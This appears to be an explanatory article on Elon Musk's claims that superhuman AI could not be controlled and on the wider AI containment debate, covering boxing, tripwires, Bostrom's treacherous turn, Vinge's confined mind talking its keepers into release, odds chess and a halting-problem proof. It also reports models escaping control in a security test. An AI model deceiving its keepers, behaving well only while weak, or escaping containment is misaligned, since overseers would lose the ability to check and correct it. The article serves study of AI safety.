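# Elon Musk's claim that a superhuman AI could not be contained, and the debate over AI containment

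## What Musk has said, and what containing an AI would mean

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and in 2015 he helped found OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. For more than a decade he has publicly warned about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). At first he doubted that people could control an AI far more intelligent than themselves, and by 2026 he was saying that he did not expect them to. Computer scientists and philosophers have studied a narrower version of this worry, known as the problem of AI containment. Containing an AI system means keeping it from affecting the world except through channels its operators have chosen, for instance by running it on a computer with no network connection and reading its answers off a screen. Some researchers think containment must fail if the system is capable enough. Others think that it can work within limits,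 that a system sealed tightly enough to be safe would be useless, or that researchers should work on the system's goals rather than on confining it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, would be far better than the best humans in nearly every field, and is what Musk means when he talks about losing control. No company has shown such a system. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, though people there still direct most of the research.

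### Musk's statements, 2014 to 2026

Musk made his best-known remark on the subject in October 2014, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He suggested that AI might be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind and said that by developing it people were "summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reports that the man in Musk's story has a pentagram and holy water and is sure that he can control the demon, but turns out to be wrong. In such stories the demon cannot cross a pentagram drawn on the floor, so this remark comes closer to describing containment than any Musk made later. He offered no argument for it. The remedy he proposed at the time was political, an international regulatory framework to oversee the technology. Two years later he put the point more mildly, telling the journalists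 Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg that "not all AI futures are benign". Leaf (2017), in *Elon Musk Fears A.I*, cites this alongside the remark about the demon.

In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in AI, then launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Fortune (2023) reported that he thought AGI had become "inevitable" and wanted a hand in how people developed it. In remarks that Fortune (2023) printed a day later, he said the choice was to "either be a spectator or a participant". That same month, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike of rival company OpenAI wrote that they currently had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. OpenAI was setting up a team to find one. Musk later went further than Sutskever and Leike, since he doubts that anyone can find one.

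Musk's earlier remarks were more tentative. On 1 November 2023, at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, he told the PA news agency that people now faced something "far smarter than the smartest human". "It's not clear to me if we can control such a thing," he said. He hoped at most to guide it in a direction that would benefit humanity. The National (2023) and City AM's *Elon Musk says AI one of the 'biggest threats' to humanity* both reported the remarks.

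The next day, in a public conversation in London with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, Musk compared AI to a magic genie and said such stories usually end badly for the person making the wishes. He also said that a humanoid robot can chase a person anywhere, so it ought to have a "hardwired local cut-off" that nobody can update from the internet. Euronews' *Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak discuss 'disruptive force' of AI* (2023) reports his reason: anyone who can update a machine's software over the internet can also override it. He was talking about robots, not a superintelligence, but the request shows that he saw a use for physical controls. His reason also applies to any attempt at containment, because a safeguard that can be reached over a network is only as secure as that network.

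Over the following two years, he began to give odds for the danger and to sound less troubled by them. In October 2024, while he was raising money for xAI, he put the chance that AI goes bad at 10% to 20% (Fortune, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI*, 2024). In July 2025, as xAI released its Grok 4 model, he thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity. He added that if it proved bad, he would still want to be there to see it (Hetzner, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, 2025).

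Musk's firmest statement is in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Elon Musk* (2026), an interview released on 5 February 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted it with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked how Musk expected a vast population of AIs to relate to a much smaller population of humans. Musk guessed that AI would exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and that the human share of the total would at some point fall below 1%. He found it difficult to imagine that humans would then be in charge. Later he supposed that there was a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, and concluded that "it would be foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". He thought people could instead try to give the AI the right values (see "The case for good values, or for not building it").

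These ratios compare total machine intelligence with total human intelligence, so they don't show how intelligent any one machine is. A ratio of a million to one could come from an enormous number of AIs, none much smarter than a capable person, that together run the factories and markets. It could also come from a few AIs far smarter than any human. Musk moves between these two cases without distinguishing them. In the first case, people would lose control because they were outnumbered and dependent on the whole, much as a small shareholder is. Researchers' discussions of containment are mostly about the second case, in which people try to confine one very capable system.

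Musk also treats today's systems as correctable. When Patel asked how xAI would deal with models that learn to cheat in training, Musk said he wanted good "debuggers", tools that trace a mistake or an attempt at deception to its origin inside the model. He praised a rival company, Anthropic, for its work on this and thought the problem solvable. His position implies a threshold somewhere between a model that engineers can still debug and an AI population with a million times humanity's intelligence. Musk has not said where he would put that threshold, so his claim is hard to test on any existing system.

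Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, credited Musk with facing an unwelcome conclusion but noted that he still planned to build such an AI. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also quoted Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought Musk had misdescribed the situation. Bensinger argued that people need not rely on an AI finding them worth keeping, because they can still push for an international ban on building superintelligence. He was objecting to the assumption that superintelligence must be built, and his objection left Musk's claim about control unchallenged.

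By the time of that interview, Musk was himself involved in developing AI. KQED's *It's Elon Musk's World. We're Just Living In It*, a radio programme from the same month, discussed his merger of xAI with SpaceX, which brought rockets and the Grok models into one company.

In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), recorded in July, editor-in-chief Zanny Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether his companies would sell humanoid robots or sell what robots under their control produced. Musk replied that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think that he would be controlling an AI vastly smarter than himself. Beddoes asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years' time. "I think it is unlikely," he said. He meant that human control was unlikely, since he immediately added that with so wide a gap in intelligence it was hard to imagine the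 chimpanzees, meaning humans, in charge. A shorter cut dated 23 July, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), carries the summary that humans will no longer be in control in ten years, which is slightly stronger than what Musk said.

Beddoes then asked him about his older statements. She recalled that about a decade earlier he had told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that he was most terrified of AIs rapidly improving themselves, and that humans would be pet Labradors at best. "Labradors are pretty happy creatures," Musk answered. He said he had been one of many signatories to the 2023 letter. He agreed that the risk was "not zero", but when she asked whether the figure of 10% to 20% still stood, he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe and neither confirmed nor withdrew the figure. He had decided to look on the bright side: "Let's enjoy the ride, is my philosophy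 at this point."

He gave two reasons for this mood. The first is that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to. The second is that people perhaps should not press a stop button if they had one, since the most likely outcome is abundance for all. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) pointed out that Musk had recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had escaped human control during a security test and hacked a start-up. The section "Does isolation hold in practice?" covers that incident.

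Seven weeks later Musk sounded different again. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Musk wrote on X, "Dario is right," according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted three chief executives now in favour of a global slowdown.

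Musk had already given an interview that seems to take this back, although it came out afterwards. *The Builders*, a programme presented by his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast it on 20 October. *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), dates the recording to 6 August, five weeks before Amodei's essay. In the interview, Musk again supposed that digital intelligence would exceed human intelligence a million-fold, and again found human control hard to imagine. He added to the chimpanzee comparison that a superintelligence might have little interest in ruling people, much as people seldom interfere with chimpanzees in a forest. A longer retelling, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports Musk repeating that no individual can halt the worldwide race and that he would rather take part than watch.

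Over these twelve years Musk became more certain of his forecast but kept changing his remedy. He called for regulation, then for a pause, then started his own company, then cheerfully resigned himself to the outcome, and lately has gone back to favoring a slower pace. He also has money at stake. Beddoes observed that, judging by the prospectus for SpaceX's share offering, nearly all of the company's revenue looked set to come from AI. Musk therefore gains if people believe nobody can stop AI. What he gains by telling investors that nobody will control it is less clear, and that is some reason to think he means it. Mowshowitz, however, gives no weight to any timeline from Musk, and the ten-year forecast is based only on Musk's guess about when AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence.

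### Control and containment

In these statements, Musk talks about control and who would be in charge, but he never says that people could not "contain" a superhuman AI. Others in the industry do use that word, including Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's work on AI. Suleyman said of superintelligence that it would be "very hard to contain something like that" or to align it to human values, The Hans India reported in *Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman Warns AI Superintelligence Could Slip Beyond Human Control*. The claim that a superhuman AI "could not be contained" is therefore a paraphrase of Musk that shifts his meaning somewhat.

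Control is the wider ability to direct, correct or stop a system, whether or not it is isolated. A company that offers a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people has not really contained it, since its words reach all of them and may influence what they do. The company may still control the chatbot, because it can retrain the model, restrict it or switch it off. A machine locked in a vault would be contained, but its keepers would have little control over it if it pursued aims they could neither read nor change. Even if Musk is right that people will lose control of AIs that already run much of the economy, they might still have been able to contain the first such AI in a laboratory.

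Containment has a physical side and an informational side. Physical containment limits the hardware, networks and machinery that a system can reach, for example by running it on an isolated computer in a guarded room with no robot arm attached. Informational containment limits what the system can learn and say, for example by keeping the news from it and letting it answer only yes or no. Either can fail without the other. A computer with no cable leading out of the room still affects the world if somebody reads its screen and acts on the output. That person may be a gatekeeper, who can decide whether to release the system or give it more access, and the system could persuade the gatekeeper to do so.

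In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, discussed containment as one of several possible safeguards. Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from the book. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, in the same post that compared AI with nuclear weapons. Bostrom distinguishes between limiting what a system can do, which he calls capability control, and shaping its goals, which he calls motivation selection.

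Under capability control he lists four methods. *Boxing* is containment as just described, as with the computer in the guarded room. *Incentive methods* leave the system some freedom but arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. For each useful answer, its keepers might give it a token that it values, and stop when it misbehaves. This works only as long as the keepers hold something the system values and cannot take. *Stunting* weakens the system, perhaps by running it on slow hardware or by withholding data, so that an AI meant for designing bridges never learns much about human psychology. *Tripwires* are automatic checks that shut a system down if they detect signs of danger. A simple one would cut the power as soon as a program that should not be using a network tried to open a connection.

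Motivation selection shapes what a system wants without limiting its powers. One example is an AI with modest ambitions, which wants only to answer the question in front of it and has no wish to gather resources or make sure its answer comes true. Bostrom also considers writing explicit rules into a system, having it work out what people would want if they thought longer and knew more, and starting from a mind with decent motives and making it more intelligent. The general goal, now usually called alignment, is to make a system's aims agree with what people want, so that nobody has to restrain it.

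In these terms, the hardwired switch that Musk asked for in 2023 is a capability control, and his hope of giving AI the right values is motivation selection. His position in 2026 is in effect that only motivation selection has a chance of working on a mind far above the human level. Bostrom had already argued for part of this view. He regarded capability control as temporary and auxiliary, since people will eventually have to rely on what a superintelligence wants unless they mean to confine it forever. But a temporary measure can still be valuable, for instance if it gives researchers time to learn how to do motivation selection, and Bostrom's view allows for that. Musk's remarks since 2023 hardly mention this benefit.

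### Three readings of the claim

The claim that humans could not contain a superhuman AI can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

It can mean that isolation would fail because the system would break out of its box or talk its keepers into releasing it. The demon and the pentagram suggest this reading, which researchers have worked on most. The theoretical question of whether any such box must fail, or be useless if it holds, is covered in "The proof that no program can decide which AIs are harmful", "The argument that a perfectly sealed AI would be useless" and "The case that containment can work within limits". The practical question of how boxes and their keepers have done so far is covered in "Could people be talked into letting an AI out?" and "Does isolation hold in practice?".

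It can also mean that people would lose control of a system already in use. Either nobody boxed the system or somebody let it out long ago because it was useful, and the question is whether its owners could still correct it or switch it off. Most of what Musk said in 2026 is about this. His million-to-one ratio describes a world in which AI is everywhere, where a record of successful containment in laboratories would not be reassuring. The chimpanzee comparison is the only argument he offers here, and it would also apply to a boxed system. "The argument that a far more intelligent mind would get free" examines that comparison, and "The case for good values, or for not building it" covers what might replace control.

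The claim can also mean that nobody could stop the technology from spreading. Even a perfect containment method is no help if most developers decline to use it. Musk plainly believes something like this. He told Beddoes that the American government could forbid its own companies to use Chinese models but could not stop the rest of the world from using them. He also said that his attempt to create a counterweight to Google had backfired, because Anthropic split off from OpenAI, the company he created for that purpose, and AI development sped up. This reading depends on how companies and states behave, and it could be true without a cleverer AI. It is also the reading on which Musk has been least consistent, since he would have no reason to tell Amodei that Amodei is right if he were certain that nothing can slow AI down. "Would companies and governments keep a capable AI contained?" covers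 this reading, along with Musk's suggestion that rival companies test one another's models before release.

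## The argument that a far more intelligent mind would get free

Musk expects people to lose control because a superintelligence would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to chimpanzees. He has never spelled out why the cleverer side must come out on top. Other writers have been trying to since the 1950s, and their versions share a common core:

1. A mind much more capable than its keepers finds options that they cannot foresee.
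2. Keepers can block only the options that they foresee.
3. So in time the mind gets out, or gets its way without leaving.

The last clause matters because a system does not need to escape if its keepers carry out its plans. The argument also assumes that the system wants something its keepers would refuse, and that at least one of the options they missed would work, which is not guaranteed even if the system finds many such options.

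### Good and Vinge

In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing warned that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", people should feel greatly humbled as a species (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Elsewhere that year, he expected the machines at some stage "to take control", according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), but neither passage explains how they would stop people from turning off the power.

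I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave an account of how machines could outgrow human intelligence that many later writers adopted. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Yet Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

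People who quote Good usually leave out that proviso, as a Gizmodo article points out. That omission hides a difficulty. Good expects the keepers to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would have to trust its advice before they could check it. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had wanted only one such oracle, a machine that answers questions, under United Nations control. He was worried that several machines might come into conflict, and did not discuss whether a single one might get free.

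The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could hold superhuman machines behind physical barriers, or bind them with rules, and examine their results in safety. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine themselves confined to their homes, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he argued, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

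At that ratio, one hour for the masters is about 114 years for the prisoner. If the masters take a ten-minute break, the prisoner has about 19 years to work on the next message. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years.

In a slightly changed version of the essay, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, has the prisoner find "a way to escape" instead. The original wording makes a stronger case. Advice works through the masters, who free the prisoner by acting on it, so no lock has to break. (The section "Could people be talked into letting an AI out?" looks at how real gatekeepers have done.)

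Vinge's prisoner also has to wait for the masters, which limits the advantage of thinking faster. If they answer one message a day, the prisoner has more than 2,700 years to think between replies, but each reply still contains only one message's worth of information about the masters and the outside world. After a few centuries of studying the same message, another century may add very little. The masters may also be able to slow the prisoner's thinking, since a computer's owner can usually reduce its speed. The prisoner's advantage therefore depends on the masters providing a very fast machine and continuing to reply.

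Vinge himself thought speed was the lesser advantage. He called a mind that is merely faster than a human's "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind could produce any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. A "strongly" superhuman mind would be better in some way that is hard for humans to describe. The distinction matters for the first premise because keepers with enough time could in principle follow the plan of a mind that was only faster than theirs, but might never follow the plan of a strongly superhuman one.

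### Bostrom, Yampolskiy, and Yudkowsky and Soares

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds a reason why the keepers would fail to predict what a system will do. They predict its behavior mainly by testing it. But a system that understands its situation has a reason to behave well while it is weak, since its keepers would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. That reason disappears once they can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behavior a "treacherous turn". If he is right, a long record of good behavior inside the box is weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous system that knew it was in a box would behave just as well.

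Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the first premise something close to a proof. Suppose a person could predict every decision that a superintelligence would make. That person could make the same decisions simply by predicting them and copying, and would then be just as capable. But the superintelligence was more capable by assumption, so nobody less capable can predict all its decisions. (Yampolskiy also relies on results about what programs can decide, which the next section covers.)

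Yampolskiy's short argument rules out only complete prediction. A beginner can't guess which move a grandmaster will play, but knows that the grandmaster's bishop will move diagonally. Similarly, the people containing an AI don't need to know what it will think of next if they can be sure that all its possible actions fall within safe bounds. The argument doesn't settle whether they can be sure of that.

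In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute note that a person playing a top chess engine cannot predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win. They expect the same of a conflict with a superintelligence, and conclude that nobody should build one (see "The case for good values, or for not building it"). They also think that chess understates the danger, because chess players know all the rules. An Aztec warrior watching the first Spanish ships arrive had no reason to expect guns. People still don't know everything that physics, biology or their own psychology permits, so a superintelligence might win by a method its keepers did not know was possible.

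Yudkowsky and Soares's version relies more heavily than the others on the gap in ability. The weaker chess player can be confident of losing because both sides start on equal terms and the game leaves plenty of room for skill. A boxed system would not start on equal terms with its keepers, and how far it could use its skill would depend on the box.

### Musk's chimpanzees

Vinge made the comparison with other animals before Musk did, writing in 1993 that Good's machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Musk gave a longer version in a television interview that Axios summarised in *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*. He said that once *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into very small habitats, and that even their jungles now have such narrow boundaries that they are "sort of like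 big cages". Patel objected in 2026 that humans, though curious about the universe, were not enlarging the chimpanzees' range. Musk replied that people had at least made protected zones for chimpanzees and had chosen not to exterminate them.

The comparison supports part of Musk's claim. Closely related species that differ in intelligence can also differ enormously in power, and the weaker one need not understand what is happening to it. A chimpanzee has no idea what a logging permit or a national park is, though either may determine where it lives. Musk's answer to Patel is also a concession, because the protected zones last only as long as humans want them to and the chimpanzees have no say in where the borders run.

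The comparison with chimpanzees is much weaker as an argument about containment. Chimpanzees did not design humans, choose the surroundings in which humans developed, test early humans for dangerous tendencies, or hold a switch that could turn them all off. Humans were free from the beginning, so their history shows only what can happen to a less intelligent species once a more intelligent one is already free. A closer parallel to containment would be a single human born in a cage that chimpanzees had built, and dependent on them for food. That human might get out, but we cannot tell from the history of the two species.

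The comparison with chimpanzees fits Musk's forecast better than it fits an AI in a laboratory. If AIs run the factories and markets, and no single switch would stop them, humans have lost most of the advantages over AI that chimpanzees never had over humans.

### The reply that intelligence is not power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that intelligence explains human dominance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they point out that modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet only modern humans can alter the planet's climate, because of their knowledge and tools. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and hold that worries about losing control should center on power rather than intelligence.

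Narayanan and Kapoor then describe the worry as a chain in which AI systems become more capable, gain more power as a result, and finally escape human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they try to make sure that powerful systems have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power that capable systems gain. An AI that is brilliant at finance cannot move a bank's money until somebody gives it access to the accounts, and the bank can first require it to perform reliably on less important work. Kapoor argued in a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment that even capable systems gain real power only through human and institutional choices.

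Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They argue that machines beat people at chess largely because people are slow, and that speed matters little in most work. In many other areas, they say, people already perform close to the limit that chance imposes, which they call "irreducible error". They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, nobody faces the frightening task of "building a galaxy brain and then keeping it in a box".

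This part of their case has held up less well than the rest. They expected AI to pull far ahead of people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, but AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Human-machine partnership is also a weaker defence than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess the human in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. People trying to contain one AI would have to trust any other AI they deferred to in order to understand it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens says they are "deeply wrong" to treat AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

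Other limits on what thinking can achieve are firmer, however, and some are mathematical. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow roughly exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the useful forecast by only about twenty days, because the errors need about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Another twenty days would require measurements a thousand times more accurate again. A more intelligent forecaster might use the data better, but could not make up for errors in the instruments. Missing data is an even simpler limit. If somebody picks a number at random and writes it down in another room, no amount of thought will reveal it. Similarly, a contained system might work out every possible layout of the building around it and still not know which one is real.

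Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, disputes the assumption that the system would want to get out. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence. LeCun also often says that the smartest people are seldom in charge. Bostrom answers that a system would not need a desire for power to resist containment. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that is still running and has resources, so almost any goal gives it some reason to resist. LeCun may be right about how people will build these systems, but the people running them would still want containment in case he is wrong.

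### Chess with a piece missing

Chess offers a way to measure how far skill can make up for a poor position. Players have ratings on the Elo scale, and the difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

For a lead of 800 points, the exponent is −2, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. From an equal start, the weaker player can expect about one point in a hundred games. The stronger player can make the game more even by giving "odds", which means starting without one of its pieces. In the comparison with containment, the missing piece stands for the advantages that the AI's keepers have at the start.

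Those advantages can be decisive against an ordinary engine. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes an amateur rated about 1100 who played Stockfish, one of the strongest engines in the world. The amateur's chances from an equal start were about one in a million. The amateur won about 2% of games when Stockfish started without a rook, and about half when it started without two bishops. When Stockfish started without its queen, it won only one game in ten, because the amateur avoided bad mistakes and traded pieces at every opportunity.

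Stockfish is a poor test, though, because it chooses moves as if its opponent will reply almost perfectly. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, so it has little basis for choosing the move that would confuse a human. Developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have built versions specially for odds play. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on one of their search methods, reports that earlier versions improved as they examined more positions, up to a limit of around 800 at queen odds. Beyond that limit, they began to play like ordinary engines, which are worse at odds chess. The new method added 150 Elo points in online games against people.

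Training for odds play also made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches in 2024 in which the engine started without a knight. In March the grandmaster David Navara beat a version with a regular network by six wins to two, with two draws. In December Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, lost to a version with a specialised network by six wins to one, with seven draws.

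The table gives results against other opponents. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, reported the rook games in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). He reported the queen games and two of the knight matches in a forum exchange with Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The unofficial match with Aleksandr Lenderman comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

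| Engine starts without | Human's time | Human opponents | Engine's wins, draws, losses | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute a game | Online players rated over 3000 at this speed | 338, 50, 58 | 81% |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
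| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |

Humans often lose to a chess engine even with a handicap that most players would call crushing. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost 14–2 when the engine gave him a knight. He expected a rook to help much more and was surprised to lose that match too, 9.5–4.5, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In the slow games in Jerusalem, nobody beat the engine with a computer-measured accuracy below 97%, and some people lost with 90–92%. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games at larger handicaps, compares the experience to playing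 while tired: "I just keep blundering."

Starting without a piece still weakens the engine a great deal. By the Elo formula, a score of 71% corresponds to a lead of about 155 points. With equal pieces, the engine's lead over the Jerusalem players would have been well over 800 points, so playing without a rook removed most of it. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow chess a player rated about 2400 would score 50% with a rook's advantage, and one rated about 2600 would do so with a knight's.

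Time to think matters almost as much. Kaufman estimates that the engine, giving rook odds, performed about 600 points better in blitz than in slow games. The engine moved quickly in both, so the extra time went to the humans. An AI's keepers would likewise be in a far better position if they could deliberate for a week than if they had to answer at once, and Vinge's example gets much of its force from denying them that time.

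Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which the engine gave up its queen in return for a knight, and players had three minutes plus one second a move. Of the grandmasters and international masters who tried, only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14. But participants found it fairly easy to draw, because the engine would generally accept a repetition of moves while it was far behind. Draws did not help them win the prize, but a similar outcome would suit the keepers of an AI very well, since they only need the system to stay contained and don't have to defeat it.

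### The premise in dispute

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that odds chess makes things too easy for the weaker side, because both players see the whole board and neither can do anything outside the rules. A player in the discussion under *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* similarly argues that engines that exploit human error overcome huge handicaps even though chess is much simpler than real life. A superintelligence also would not have to spend thousands of years accumulating knowledge and tools as humans did, because developers train AI on much of what people have already written down. It could not forecast the weather months ahead, but it could look for a plan that works in any weather.

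These are fair answers to Narayanan and Kapoor's general claim that intelligence does not bring power, but they don't show that a system in a particular box would have any workable plan for getting out. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a near-beginner who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games describes beating the engine on the ninth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights. The player won by trading off the engine's remaining pieces until it had so few possible moves that the player could check each one. At noughts and crosses, even a superintelligence could not beat a careful child, because the game has no winning move against correct play.

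The second premise, that keepers can block only what they foresee, is false as it stands, because a steel door stops every plan that depends on getting through it, including plans the guard never imagined. A defender of the argument has to say that the unforeseen plan will use a way out that the guard did not recognise, which is really a claim about the first premise. Most people in the debate would accept that a far more capable mind would think of things its keepers could not. They disagree about whether any of those unforeseen ideas would work once the keepers have chosen the machine, the information it receives and how they use its answers.

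The chess results suggest that this depends heavily on how much room the stronger side has, so a general verdict on "superhuman AI" is hard to defend either way. Leela's odds versions had also played more than a million games by December 2025, and their developers could adjust them after every defeat, whereas a contained system whose first attempt failed might not get a second. But it could wait for a good moment, and its keepers would have to avoid mistakes the whole time.

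## The proof that no program can decide which AIs are harmful

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no program can correctly predict, for every AI and every input, whether the AI will cause harm. People who could not foresee an AI's behavior themselves might use such a program to check the AI's code and the data it was about to receive, and run the AI only if the program reported that no harm would follow. A revised version of the paper appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The proof is short and correct, but it supports much less than the title suggests.

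### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that prints the numbers from 1 to 10, and others run forever, such as one that jumps back to its first line whenever it reaches its last.

It is often hard to tell whether a program will ever stop. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is the sum of 5 and 23. A short program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping if it finds a counterexample, so it will run forever only if the conjecture is true. Running the program shows whether the conjecture is true only if the program stops, because someone who has watched it for a year still can't tell whether it will stop the next day.

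The halting problem is to write one program, Halt(T, I), that takes any program T and any input I, always finishes, and correctly reports whether T would stop when run on I. Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write it, and the logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result independently. To see why, suppose that somebody has written Halt, and use it to build a program called Contrary:

1. Contrary receives the text of some program P.
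2. It uses Halt to find out whether P would stop if P received its own text as input.
3. If Halt answers yes, Contrary loops forever. If Halt answers no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it loops forever if Halt reports that it will stop, and stops if Halt reports that it will loop forever. Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Halt to a library catalogue that states, for every book, whether it will have a sequel. The catalogue fails as soon as one author looks up his own book and does the opposite.

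Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single program can answer it correctly for all of its infinitely many inputs. The term doesn't apply to a single case, such as one program with one input, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" gives the right answer, though people may not know which.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running program R on input D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if FALSE.

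To show that nobody can write Harm, they construct a program called HaltHarm(T, I), which has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.

Step 1 harms nobody, because T is a computation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if it reaches step 2, which it does only if T stops.

If Harm existed, anyone could find out whether T stops on I by running Harm on HaltHarm, with T and I as HaltHarm's input. TRUE would mean that T stops, and FALSE would mean that it runs forever. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

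With the Goldbach program as T, HaltHarm looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and attacks people if it finds one. It is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so Harm would have to settle the conjecture to classify this one program correctly.

The argument so far does not depend on intelligence. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system can run any program, that its inputs include every program, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. A superintelligence could then run HaltHarm with any T, so predicting everything it might do would require solving the halting problem. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm can solve every instance of it.

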